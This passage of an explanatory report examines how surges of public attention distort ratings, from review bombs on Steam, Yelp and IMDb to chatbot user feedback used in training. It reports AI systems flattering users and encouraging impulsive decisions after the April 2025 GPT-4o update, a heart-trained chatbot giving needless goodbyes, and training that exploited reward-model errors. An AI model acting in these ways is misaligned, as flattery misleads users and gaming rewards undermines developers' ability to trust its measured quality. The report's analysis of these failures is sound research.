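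That loss of precision can outweigh the benefit of using a judge. Lee and colleagues tested seven AI judges against human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. No judge was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise than one based on the same number of human labels alone, though the correction did help on an easier benchmark. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that reusing a judge's error rates for a new model assumes the judge makes the same mistakes with that model's answers.

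Old labels can work well if the assumption holds. Angelopoulos and colleagues used 421,238 labeled images from 2013 to estimate what share of the material photographed by an underwater camera in 2014 was plankton. That share had changed between the two years, but the classifier's error rates were stable enough that the interval contained the true figure from hand labels. This is a much easier case than ratings or searches because news coverage doesn't affect how plankton look.

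Weights can also help when the trusted cases are not a random sample. Under a covariate shift with a known ratio, Angelopoulos and colleagues multiply each gap by $q(x)/p(x)$. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) applies this idea to comment moderation, where the share of problematic content can differ between comments that moderators have labeled and the rest. As in the example of new users, such weights cannot correct for changes in behavior among people with the same visible characteristics.

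### Fresh labels at every step

Recent work on drift supports collecting new labels continuously. *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (2026) gave its models the context of each case so that they could learn a different relation for each context. This did nothing to prevent accuracy from collapsing over time. This is to be expected, because a model cannot learn the relation for a new period without labels from that period.

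In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) collect one trusted label and 15 unlabeled cases at every step. They use prediction-powered inference to estimate the model's average error since monitoring began. They raise an alarm when a lower bound on that error exceeds an upper bound on its normal level by more than a set tolerance. The limit on false alarms holds regardless of the kind of shift or the quality of the proxy score.

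| Test | Error passes the limit | Alarm with labels and scores | Alarm with labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, increasingly noisy images | Step 600 | About step 760 | About step 800 |
| Language model, harder questions | Step 280 | About step 500 | About step 530 |

In the image test, a monitor without any trusted labels never raised an alarm. Adding cheap scores shortened the delay by about 20 percent in the first test and 12 percent in the second, so most of the protection came from the trusted labels. The alarms were still slow, partly because the monitor averaged all results since the start, so earlier good results diluted a recent decline. At one step a day, the language model's alarm would have come more than seven months after its error passed the limit, long after most bursts of news are over. At 100 steps a day, the delay would be just over two days, but the monitor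 would need 100 trusted labels a day.

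## 2017–2026: How rating sites handle sudden public attention

Game stores, restaurant guides and film databases have dealt with surges of attention for years, usually without any trusted labels. Their data closely resemble the feedback AI developers collect, because the ratings are stars or thumbs given by volunteers, and a news story can bring in thousands of volunteers within days. The best-known surge is the review bomb, a burst of negative ratings meant to lower a score.

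### Steam excludes whole periods

On Steam, Valve's PC game store, players either recommend a game or not. The store shows the percentage of positive reviews over the last 30 days and over the game's lifetime. In 2017, players flooded *Firewatch* with negative reviews because its developer had made a copyright claim against a popular streamer who used racist language, according to Tom's Hardware's *Valve Responds To Steam 'Review Bombs' With New Histograms*.

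Valve responded by adding a chart of positive and negative reviews over time to each game's page. GamesBeat found a warning on the *Firewatch* page about a high volume of negative reviews from September 11 to 16. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Steam now fighting review bombs with diagrams* reported that Valve had rejected two stronger measures. Valve kept review scores because players had asked for them, and it decided against blocking new reviews during a surge because it did not want to stop players from discussing their complaint.

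In March 2019 Valve went further and began to exclude "off-topic review bombs" from scores. Shacknews' *Valve to remove off-topic review bombs from Steam scores* reprinted the company's statement, which sets out the procedure:

1. A tool monitors reviews of every game and flags unusual activity almost immediately, without analyzing the cause.
2. Valve employees look through reviews and community discussions to find the cause.
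3. If they decide that the complaints have no bearing on whether future buyers will be happy with the game, they mark the period and notify the developer.
4. No review from that period counts toward the score, whatever its content.

The reviews stay visible, and users can choose to see scores that include them. When Valve ran the tool on Steam's entire history, off-topic review bombs were only a small share of the anomalies it found. Removing surges automatically, as Google's spike detector did, would therefore have discarded mostly reviews with other causes.

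Valve acted on 44 review bombs in 2019, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Valve say they addressed 44 "review bombs" on Steam last year* (2020). Reviews from the periods Valve excluded also seem to be missing from data that researchers use. In *Ask More, Hear Less*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analyzed a public set of 21.6 million Steam reviews of 315 games. The set has no reviews of *Rocket League* for May 1–9, 2019, just after Epic Games, which runs a rival store, bought the game's studio. They found 15 such days across three games. Anyone who trains a model on these data is therefore relying on Valve's decisions about what to exclude, probably without noticing.

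### Yelp pauses new reviews

According to its report for 2024, Yelp, a US site for reviews of local businesses, has employees investigate when software detects an unusual spike in activity on a business's page. They may then post an alert and temporarily block new reviews, the kind of lock that Valve rejected. Once activity subsides, they remove reviews that do not reflect firsthand experience, even if Yelp agrees with the opinions in them.

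In the United States, Yelp placed 920 of these alerts in 2024 and removed more than 56,900 reviews in connection with them. For 2025, it reported more than 1,450 alerts and 80,000 removals, and said viral social media posts caused three quarters of the incidents.

The 2024 presidential campaign produced some of the clearest cases for removing reviews. After JD Vance visited a Primanti Bros. restaurant in Pittsburgh, Yelp placed alerts on 35 of the chain's pages. His visit to one branch gave reviewers no information about the food at the other 34. Yelp removed over 6,700 reviews after that visit and similar ones by Kamala Harris to a spice shop and Donald Trump to a McDonald's.

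A surge of reviews can also push a rating both up and down. According to Yelp's 2023 report, people with no experience of a Colorado bakery reviewed it in 2018, some to support and some to oppose its refusal to serve a same-sex couple. Such a surge could leave the average rating almost unchanged but nearly useless for judging the cakes, so a site that monitored only the average might miss the surge.

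When a site pauses reviews, a real customer who visits during the pause cannot post and may never come back to do so. Steam's method avoids this problem because its employees can restore an excluded period if they change their minds. Yelp's figures cover only alerts and removals, so they don't show how many genuine reviews it loses during pauses.

The effects can also last. Gazetteer SF (2025) found that the page of the San Francisco restaurant Suppenküche still had an alert after a surge, and that 276 reviews were left out of its rating. Some of those may be unrelated to the surge, since Yelp's automated software also sets aside reviews it rates as less reliable, about 17 percent of all reviews in 2025.

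### IMDb changes the weights

IMDb, a film database, lets users rate films from 1 to 10. In May 2023 it posted a notice on the page for Disney's remake of *The Little Mermaid*, whose casting of Halle Bailey had drawn racist attacks. IMDb said its "rating mechanism" had detected "unusual voting activity" and that "an alternate weighting calculation" had been applied. It did not mention any human decision.

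TheWrap's *‘The Little Mermaid’ Review-Bombing Prompts IMDb to Tweak Rating System* reported that more than 17,000 of the film's 43,000 ratings were 1s. Fortune (2023) had earlier counted 13,000 of 33,000, almost the same share, so the surge had not yet begun to fade. IMDb displayed a score of 7.0, although the unweighted average was 4.7, according to The Daily Dot.

These numbers allow a rough estimate of the correction. If 17,000 of 43,000 ratings were 1s and the overall average was 4.7, the other 26,000 averaged about 7.12. Suppose IMDb reduced only the weight of the 1s, to a fraction $w$ of a normal rating. Then

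$$\frac{17w \times 1 + 26 \times 7.12}{17w + 26} = 7.0$$

which gives a $w$ of about 0.03. That is almost the same as deleting them. It also leaves little room for a discount on the 10s, though the Daily Dot thought fans had probably given many of those to offset the 1s. The estimate is only approximate, since the figures may come from different days and IMDb may weight accounts rather than scores.

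Scores on other sites cannot show whether 7.0 was right, because each measures something different among different people. ScreenCrush listed approval from 68 percent of critics and 95 percent of verified fans on Rotten Tomatoes, and a score of 59 on Metacritic.

### Who takes part in a surge?

Cantone, Tomaselli and Mazzeo (2021), in *Ideology-driven polarisation in online ratings*, studied one of the largest review bombs, against the video game *The Last of Us Part II*. Many people who criticized the game objected to its female protagonists and gay romance. The researchers collected 65,466 user reviews from Metacritic, a site that combines critics' scores and lets any registered user rate a game from 0 to 10. They analyzed the 51,120 reviews in English.

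Very low scores dominated the first four to six days after the game's release in June 2020. A slower wave of very high scores followed, and the average rose from below 5 to settle at 5.7 after 40 days. About 70 percent of all scores were 0, 1 or 10. Some of the people who gave a 10 admitted that the game did not deserve it and that they wanted to cancel out the review bombers' scores.

Excluding the first week would therefore have replaced one bias with another, because it would have removed most of the attack but kept most of the response. A spike detector is less likely to flag the response because it built up gradually.

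Giving less weight to new accounts, a natural use of the methods for a changing mix of raters, would not have helped either. It would have lowered the game's score further, because the 79 percent of English-language reviewers who had never reviewed anything else on the site gave it an average of 5.15, compared with 4.63 from experienced users. Fewer than 4 percent of the reviews showed signs of being fake, although Metacritic may already have deleted others. Most participants seem to have been real people with strong opinions, so a search for fake accounts would not have removed them.

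### Can software recognize a review bomb?

In *A NLP Approach to "Review Bombing" in Metacritic PC Videogames User Ratings*, Coronado-Blázquez (2024) trained a classifier to recognize review bombing from the words people use. The classifier was 88 percent accurate. It missed 27 percent of the bombing reviews and wrongly flagged 4 percent of the others.

These error rates would be a serious problem in ordinary weeks. If 100 of 10,000 reviews were part of a review bomb, the classifier would catch 73 of them and wrongly flag 396 others, so about 84 percent of its flags would be wrong. The classifier would be more useful after another method had detected a surge.

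The labels are a deeper problem because nobody checked the reviewers' motives. Coronado-Blázquez selected 68 games whose average user score was at least 4 points out of 10 below the critics' average, then labeled scores of 1 or less as bombing. A player who gave a 0 because the game kept crashing would count as a bomber, so the accuracy figure mainly measures how well words predict a very low score. The most predictive words included "refund", "money", "promise" and "lie", which customers who felt cheated would also be likely to use.

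Coronado-Blázquez describes a surge of negative reviews of *Overwatch 2* on Metacritic. About two thirds of the game's reviews there are in Chinese, and 97 percent of those are negative. The reviewers lost access to their accounts when the developer's agreement with its Chinese partner ended, which buyers in China needed to know but buyers in France could ignore. Separate scores by language would have served both groups better than keeping or excluding the whole surge.

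### When the product really has got worse

Chen and colleagues checked Steam's scores against developers' announcements, a rare source of outside evidence. They classified the announcements without looking at any reviews and identified 143 failures, such as outages and lost progress, in 63 games. They then compared reviews from around each announcement with those from the preceding weeks, and subtracted the change in quiet periods. The score fell by an average of 1.0 point around failures announced before October 2019, when Steam began prompting players for reviews, and by 2.9 points around later ones.

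Falls in the score are therefore evidence of real faults. In the earlier period, the fall began in the week before the announcement, so players were complaining before the developer acknowledged the problem. The check isn't fully independent, because a wave of bad reviews may persuade a developer to apologize. Reviews by people with less than two hours of play barely reflected the failures, so newcomers' reviews alone would not be a reliable test of whether a surge is justified.

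An invented example shows the effect of exclusion when a real fault causes the negative reviews. A game normally gets 100 reviews a day, 80 of them positive. For five days, 400 extra negative reviews arrive each day. If the cause is a broken update, approval among the usual 100 reviewers also falls to 40 percent until the developer fixes it. The table compares the usual reviewers' approval rate with a 30-day score, both five days and 30 days after the surge begins.

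| Cause | Day 5: usual reviewers' approval | Day 5: full score | Day 5: surge excluded | Day 30: usual reviewers' approval | Day 30: full score | Day 30: surge excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political campaign | 80% | 48% | 80% | 80% | 48% | 80% |
| Broken update, fixed after five days | 40% | 44% | 80% | 80% | 44% | 80% |
| Broken update, never fixed | 40% | 44% | 80% | 40% | 24% | 40% |

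On day 5 the full scores for a campaign and a broken update are nearly identical, so someone has to find out what people are complaining about. Excluding the surge is right for the campaign but hides the broken update when buyers most need to know about it. A fault that remains shows up in later reviews, but if the developer fixes it, keeping the surge holds the score down for about a month.

Valve excludes a period of reviews from the score only when the complaints are unrelated to the product or service. Complaints about a bug still count, and Steamworks' *User Reviews*, Valve's guide for developers, advises those who have introduced one to fix it and wait for the anger to pass.

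### The dispute over sincere complaints

Valve argues for excluding review bombs because the score is meant to estimate how likely a future buyer is to be happy. PC Gamer's *Valve takes steps against Steam review bombs* describes how angry players left thousands of negative reviews on two older games in the *Metro* series after a publisher made *Metro Exodus* exclusive to Epic's store. The older games had not changed. Steam is also less likely to feature a game once its score drops below 40 percent. However, Valve reports that it has seen no correlation between review bombs and purchases, which weakens this argument.

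The hardest cases are sincere complaints about something other than the game. After "long debates", Valve decided to treat surges of reviews about digital rights management (DRM), software that restricts how customers can use a game, as off-topic. It reasoned that most players care little about DRM and that those who do will look into it before buying. Yet Valve calls complaints about business practices "valid feedback" in its guide for developers, and in 2017 it wrote that review bombers were "fulfilling the goal of User Reviews" by voicing their opinion.

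The rules also treat the same complaint differently depending on how many people make it at once. A lone review about DRM counts toward the score, and if moderators flag it as off-topic, it only becomes less visible. During a surge that Valve excludes, the same review doesn't count, and neither does an unrelated review by someone who disliked the game. Valve acknowledges this loss and says its employees cannot read every review. It expects the score to remain accurate because review bombs are usually brief. That is reasonable for a fault that later reviewers will also notice, but a change in license terms may provoke one burst of complaints and then apply to every buyer for years.

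Sorting individual reviews by topic would avoid excluding everyone, but people can easily get around it. Nearly two thirds of the reviews that mentioned technical features in Cantone and colleagues' study still gave a 0, 1 or 10. Very negative reviews also became more technical over time, perhaps because review bombers had learned that political complaints were less persuasive. The researchers warn that suppressing reviews can make a site look biased, particularly once the media have covered the dispute.

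### Asking more people

A site can also weaken a campaign by collecting more ordinary ratings, as Steam did with a prompt that appears after about three hours of play. In 271 games that Chen and colleagues followed, the daily average per game rose from 23.4 to 65.7 positive reviews and from 5.2 to 6.4 negative ones. At those rates, a campaign of 500 negative reviews would have cut a typical 30-day score from 82 to 52 percent before the prompt, but only from 91 to 74 percent afterward.

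The added reviews also make the score slower to show a real decline. Chen and colleagues applied Steam's rating categories to reviews written just after three hours of play. In months when reviews by newer players turned sharply negative, the category dropped 42 percent of the time before the prompt was introduced and 12 percent of the time afterward. Among reviews written just before three hours, the figure fell only from 47 to 41 percent. The researchers recommend resetting the boundaries between categories after introducing a prompt, though more sensitive boundaries would also cause more false alarms.

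Cantone and colleagues propose a jury of experienced users who would judge reviews assigned to them by the site. Their verdicts would determine how much each review counts. Because jurors could not choose their cases, a campaign would find it harder to take over the process. If the site assigned reviews at random, it would also have something close to the small trusted sample that prediction-powered inference requires. The proposal is untested, and jurors who have followed the same controversy may be as divided as the reviewers.

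## 2022–2026: Feedback from chatbot users as training data

Steam and Yelp use ratings to inform customers, while chatbot companies also use them to change the product. Since ChatGPT's public release in 2022, developers have been able to collect feedback from chatbot users as well as paid raters. They can use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, emoji and follow-up messages from users as a reward in training, or to help select training examples or decide which version to release.

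Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* describes a coding model that the company updates about every five hours, using signals from users' latest interactions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, the company continuously trains the router that chooses which model answers a question, partly on records of when users switch models. News-driven spikes in flu searches usually lasted several days. If a burst of excitement among chatbot users lasted as long, a model updated every five hours could learn from it many times before it faded.

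### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the clicks probably made the problem worse. OpenAI's account doesn't describe a version trained without the clicks, so it is unclear how much they contributed.

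An invented example shows how an extra signal can change which answer wins. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.4 and 0.8. If the thumbs signal has weight $w$ and the main signal has weight $1-w$, the total scores are

$$\text{frank} = 0.7 - 0.3w, \qquad \text{flattering} = 0.5 + 0.3w$$

The flattering answer wins when $w$ is above one third. If public excitement raised its thumbs score by another 0.2, that threshold would fall to one quarter. A weight that is safe in ordinary weeks could therefore be too high during a surge of attention.

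According to OpenAI's account, the company trained the model on users' feedback clicks, which had a lasting bias toward agreeable answers. The account does not describe a surge of public attention before the release, and the public outcry came afterward.

OpenAI's checks before the release missed the problem. The model's results on standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In small A/B tests, which compare versions on live users, people seemed to like the new model. Those tests relied partly on the same thumbs data as the training, so they shared its bias. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. It began a full rollback on April 28 and later committed to blocking releases over behavior problems even when A/B tests look good.

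### Predicting "Love" reactions

Meta tested the effects of deliberately training a chatbot to please its users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used "Love" reactions, heart emoji that users can add to the Meta AI chatbot's responses, as the training signal. They chose this signal partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in the second week.

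Users give a heart to only about 0.1 percent of chatbot responses. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples, adding enough responses with hearts to raise their share to 10 percent. They treated every response without a heart as a negative example, even if the user was satisfied with it.

To test the reward model, Han and colleagues had it score ten successive versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts. None of those versions had been trained directly to earn Love reactions. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate of Love reactions in live A/B tests. Although the model predicted these reactions very well, it was poor at telling factual responses from false ones and sometimes penalized justified refusals. Han and colleagues recommend using it to approve new versions only alongside checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy, instruction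 following and safety, because on its own it would give too much weight to a positive tone.

They then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight on the Love score. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3.

| Weight on Love | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Safety violations on test prompts | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
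| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the highest weight on hearts said goodbye even when users weren't leaving, sometimes in several turns in a row. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4 and 16 percent, but these percentages aren't meaningful because a reward model's scores can only be compared by their differences. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the gap of 0.25 between the original and the most heavily trained version means that the original's answer would win about 56 percent of comparisons.

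A/B tests offer some protection against attention shifts because both groups use the chatbot at the same time. If news makes everyone 20 percent more likely to give a heart, the relative difference between the groups stays the same. The test can still mislead if the news attracts people who prefer one version for reasons other than quality.

The training labels come from ordinary traffic, without a comparison group, so they lack this protection. Reactions are also so rare that a few users can shift the total. A million responses bring only about 1,000 hearts, so 20 people giving five extra hearts each would raise the total by 10 percent, about the same increase as the moderate version produced.

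### CharacterFlywheel

Another Meta team used feedback more cautiously in a chatbot that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of its model, eight of them released after the public launch in July 2024. Each version went through a similar cycle:

1. Collect conversations with the current version from users and internal testers.
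2. Remove private or unsafe material and near-duplicates, and limit each character to 3 percent of the sample.
3. Have trained annotators compare responses, and train a reward model on their choices.
4. Train separate user-signal models on behavior, such as whether a user gives a thumbs-up or continues the conversation within ten minutes.
5. Use these models to select good responses as training examples, then train the chatbot further by reinforcement learning, with the annotators' preferences as the main reward.
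6. Test the new version against the current one for seven days on randomly assigned users.

The limit in step 2 keeps a character that suddenly goes viral from dominating the training data, but it does not correct for a change in mood across all characters.

Seven of the eight released versions increased engagement, by up to 8.8 percent on a measure of how many people used the chatbot and 19.4 percent on a measure of how much they used it. But engagement is itself a behavioral signal, and people can spend more time with a chatbot without getting better answers.

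In a small study, predictions of thumbs-up and continued conversation agreed well with the annotators' preferences. Nie and colleagues nevertheless decided that user-signal models were unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

- **Delayed reactions.** Users often ignore a helpful clarifying question and give a thumbs-up to the final answer. The model then learns to prefer long answers to questions.
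- **Flattery at the end.** Thumbs-up clicks often come at the end of a conversation, when thanks and good wishes are common. Nie and colleagues compare this bias with ChatGPT's sycophancy.
- **Approval that differs by task.** The ratio of positive to negative ratings varies between, for example, romantic role-play and image generation. A model can predict many ratings by recognizing the task, without judging the answer.
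- **Earlier turns.** The models put too much weight on how satisfied the user already seemed, and too little on the latest response.

Because approval rates differ between tasks, a shift in attention could also make quality appear to change when it has not. Suppose users approve of 90 percent of role-play responses and 60 percent of images. If each makes up half of all ratings, overall approval is 75 percent. If a viral trend raises images' share of ratings to 80 percent, overall approval falls to 66 percent, although neither kind of response has got worse.

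The team became more cautious after version 12 failed. Its reward-model scores beat the previous version's in 70.7 percent of comparisons on user traffic, but only 43.7 percent on internal traffic. In the live test, the number of people using the chatbot barely changed, and the amount of use fell by 2.9 percent. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model, and they now aim to keep such win rates below 65 percent. They still use the thumbs-up and continuation models to help rank candidate training examples, which is less likely to exploit the signals' flaws.

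The team also had good reason to use recent conversations, because training on prompts from the latest version's traffic gave 10.6 percent more use per user than training on older prompts. But recent conversations also bring any current surge of attention into the chatbot's training.

### News and app ratings

The clearest measurements of how news affects users' ratings of chatbots come from app stores. In late February 2026, Anthropic declined a partnership with the US Department of War, and OpenAI then announced its own. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, cites estimates from the analytics company Sensor Tower that one-star reviews of ChatGPT rose 775 percent on Saturday, February 28, doubled on Sunday, and rose another 480 percent on Monday to more than 5,000. If these figures all refer to the same daily count, it grew about a hundredfold in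 three days, from roughly 50. Five-star reviews fell by half over the weekend.

The criticism was about a contract, so most of these reviews probably contained little information about ChatGPT's answers. Yelp removed similar reviews after politicians visited restaurants.

The news also changed who was using the apps. US downloads of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, rose 37 percent on Friday and 51 percent on Saturday, so they doubled in two days. Claude's daily US users increased about 27 percent from Thursday to Sunday. Lee notes that a new feature for importing memories from other chatbots may have helped attract paying users.

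These figures do not cover thumbs-up clicks inside the apps, but they help illustrate how much newcomers could affect approval rates. If all the additional users were new, they would make up about 21 percent of the total. If 80 percent of new users and 50 percent of regulars approved, as in the earlier invented website example, the newcomers would raise overall approval by about six points even if the chatbot stayed the same.

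### Model launches

Launches bring both attention and a new product, which makes the effects of the two harder to separate. In *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026) collected 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit communities between October 2022 and December 2025. They used a language model to classify posts as positive, neutral or negative about the chatbot they mentioned, then compared equal periods before and after each release.

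| Release | Posts before | Posts after | Change in positive share (points) | Change in negative share (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 119 | 2,253 | −8.1 | +16.0 |
| Grok 3 | 331 | 1,839 | +4.2 | +8.0 |
| GPT-5 | – | – | −3.5 | +10.3 |
| Claude 4 | – | – | +5.3 | −10.5 |

*A dash means that the paper's main text gives no count.*

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, attracted far more users than its servers could handle. Many complaints were about errors and downtime, and others were about censorship. The attention had caused a real decline in service, so a developer would need to exclude complaints about outages only when measuring how well the model wrote or reasoned.

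Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, drew both more praise and more criticism, and many posts were about Musk and politics. After GPT-4o launched in 2024, the share of posts about unmet expectations rose by 19.4 percentage points. Users had seen a demonstration of features, such as real-time voice, that were missing or limited at first. Publicity can make people less satisfied by raising their expectations.

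Rahimzadeh and colleagues compared posts rather than following the same people over time, so they could not tell how much of each change came from newcomers and how much from regular users changing their minds. People who post on Reddit may also differ from those who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down in an app.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Some users protested, and within days the company restored the old model for paying customers. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, and a petition to bring it back reached almost 21,000 signatures, according to TechRadar's *'I'm grieving'*.

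For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 original #keep4o posts published on X between August 2025 and March 2026. Posting spiked when OpenAI first removed GPT-4o and was highest around the model's final retirement. The posts came from 6,270 accounts, an average of almost ten each, so counting posts greatly overstates the number of people involved.

Most of these users appear to have been sincere. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), a study of 1,482 posts from the first wave, found that about 13 percent described dependence on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks and about 27 percent expressed attachment to it. In Wu's larger collection, 28 percent of the posts that gave a reason cited the lack of an equivalent replacement. A thumbs-down for GPT-5 from such a user could mean that an answer was bad, that it disrupted an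 established way of working, or that the user missed the old model.

The campaign clearly influenced OpenAI's product decisions, but its effect on training is only plausible. GPT-5's router is trained partly on users' switches between models, so a switch made in protest could have counted as a judgment about an answer. OpenAI also said it would track GPT-4o usage to decide when to retire the model (Fortune, 2026), which gave campaigners a reason to use it more than they otherwise would.

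### Complaints about real faults

A surge of complaints can also reflect a real problem. In August 2025, users began reporting that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes the early reports as difficult to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. As the reports became more frequent and persistent, the company investigated and found three separate bugs.

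One bug, introduced on August 5, sent about 0.8 percent of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests made the problem much worse, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16 percent of requests. Complaints spiked on August 29, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with the change. Its evaluations had missed the decline in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations.

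Suppose users give a thumbs-down to 2 percent of normal responses and 10 percent of faulty ones. If 0.8 percent of responses are faulty, the overall thumbs-down rate rises only to 2.06 percent, which would be easy to miss. If 16 percent are faulty, it rises to 3.3 percent, but news that made everyone more inclined to complain could produce the same rate. Comparing groups of servers might distinguish the two causes, because a server fault affects some users much more than others, while news should affect users of all servers.

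The same difficulty returned in the spring of 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Fortune (2026) reported that some customers had canceled their subscriptions and that some felt "gaslit" by the company's response. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three product changes made between March 4 and April 16:

- The company lowered the default amount of reasoning to reduce delays.
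- A bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions.
- An instruction to write shorter responses made its coding worse.

Internal evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first. In one test from a later, broader set, the instruction to be brief lowered performance by 3 percent.

In both cases, dismissing the complaints as a wave of public annoyance would have hidden real faults. But these cases don't show how often surges in complaints are justified, because companies have more reason to publish a detailed explanation when they find a fault than when they find nothing.

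### What a direct test would require

No published study appears to have isolated how an attention spike affects the feedback used to train a chatbot. The app-store data measure a response to news, and the Reddit and X studies measure public discussion, but none of them tests whether those reactions affect a reward model. The Meta studies examine training on user feedback but do not examine a surge of attention.

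The contract dispute of February 2026 would suit such a study because the news had little to do with the quality of answers. A company could compare thumbs-down rates before and after the news for a model it had not changed that week, separating regular users from newcomers. Experts could grade a random sample of answers from both periods without knowing the dates. If the grades stayed level while regular users gave more thumbs-down ratings on similar requests, the news would be the likely cause. The company could then train one reward model with that week's feedback and another without it to see whether the surge changed which answers scored higher.

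## Does recalibration work for reward models?

ARGO recovered from the search surge of 2012–13 because the CDC supplied a new trusted figure every week. Yang and colleagues wrote that the method could work with any suitable reference measure and any set of signals. On paper, a reward model has all the parts it needs:

| Part | ARGO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Influenza-like illness (ILI), one number a week | Quality of each response to each prompt |
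| Reference measure | CDC reports | No official figure; usually paid raters' choices |
| Proxy signal | Volumes of 100 search terms | Scores learned from comparisons, clicks or other behavior |
| Delay | One to three weeks | Hours for a rating, days to years for an outcome |
| Window | Latest 104 weeks | Latest round of labels, a sample, or everything so far |
| Refit | Weekly | Every few hours to every few weeks |
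| Main assumption | Searches depend only on current illness | Ratings depend only on current quality |

In both cases, the assumption in the last row fails when public attention surges. ARGO tolerates this because the next CDC report shows how far off its estimate was.

### The case for transfer

Developers have refreshed reward models with new labels for years. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, refreshed theirs about once a week. They trained the best chatbot they could, had crowdworkers compare its responses, and trained new reward models and chatbots on the old and new comparisons together. This kind of training makes a model's responses less varied, so they gave the crowdworkers several versions at once.

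A controlled test suggests that the fresh labels themselves helped. Bai and colleagues trained one chatbot on about 44,000 older comparisons and another on an equally large set, two thirds of which came from newer and better models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second chatbot.

Refreshing is now routine and often faster. Nie and colleagues produced 15 versions of Meta's character chatbot between January 2024 and September 2025, about one every six weeks. Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of Tab, its code-suggestion model, and collect data for the next training step.

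A small trusted sample can also correct the average of a large, cheap one, whatever made the two differ, as in prediction-powered inference. A developer could collect ratings from all users, have experts grade a random sample every week, and refit the reward model to the experts' grades. If public excitement inflated the users' ratings, the developer would see it within a week or so by comparing them with the grades, and the refit could reduce the influence of the affected signals, much as ARGO drops queries.

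Bai and colleagues' 2022 work differed from this plan because they refitted their reward models to more choices by crowdworkers, the same kind of label they had used before. They wanted examples of better responses, because their reward models were least reliable at high scores. If the crowdworkers had had a burst of enthusiasm, the new reward model would have learned it from their labels. Refitting recalibrates a reward model only if the new labels are more trustworthy than the signal they correct.

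Nie and colleagues come closer to having a reference like the CDC's reports, since they rely mainly on trained annotators and treat user behavior as a noisy supplement. But annotators' preferences are still a much weaker reference than those reports. Nie and colleagues also discard pairs of responses that differ too much in length or number of emoji, so that the reward model does not learn to favor those features.

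### How many trusted labels would it take?

ARGO estimates one number a week, whereas a reward model has to rank the possible responses to any prompt a user might type. Even a much easier task requires many labels. Suppose a developer wants to know how far the reward model's average score is from the experts' average for one kind of request, such as medical questions. If the gaps for individual responses have a standard deviation of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, estimating the average gap to within 2 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence, takes

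$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.4}{0.02}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}540$$

trusted labels. For 50 kinds of request, the total is about 77,000 in every period, considerably more than the 44,000 comparisons in the older dataset of Bai and colleagues. Accepting an error of 5 points would reduce the total to about 12,300.

Those labels would correct the averages but not the rankings. If the reward model overrates flattering answers to medical questions, subtracting the average gap from every medical answer still leaves the flattering ones ranked too high. The developer needs to know how much larger the gap is for flattering answers than for frank ones. The variance of a difference between two independent averages is the sum of their variances, so the same precision requires about 3,070 labels for each type of answer, or about 6,150 for a single kind of request.

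This arithmetic is too pessimistic for some errors because it treats every kind of request as a separate problem. If raters reward flattery everywhere, labels for medical questions also help correct answers about travel. But an attention shift may affect only one subject, and labels for other subjects would reveal little about it. A developer who knows which subject is in the news can have the experts focus on it, but may miss an unexpected change elsewhere.

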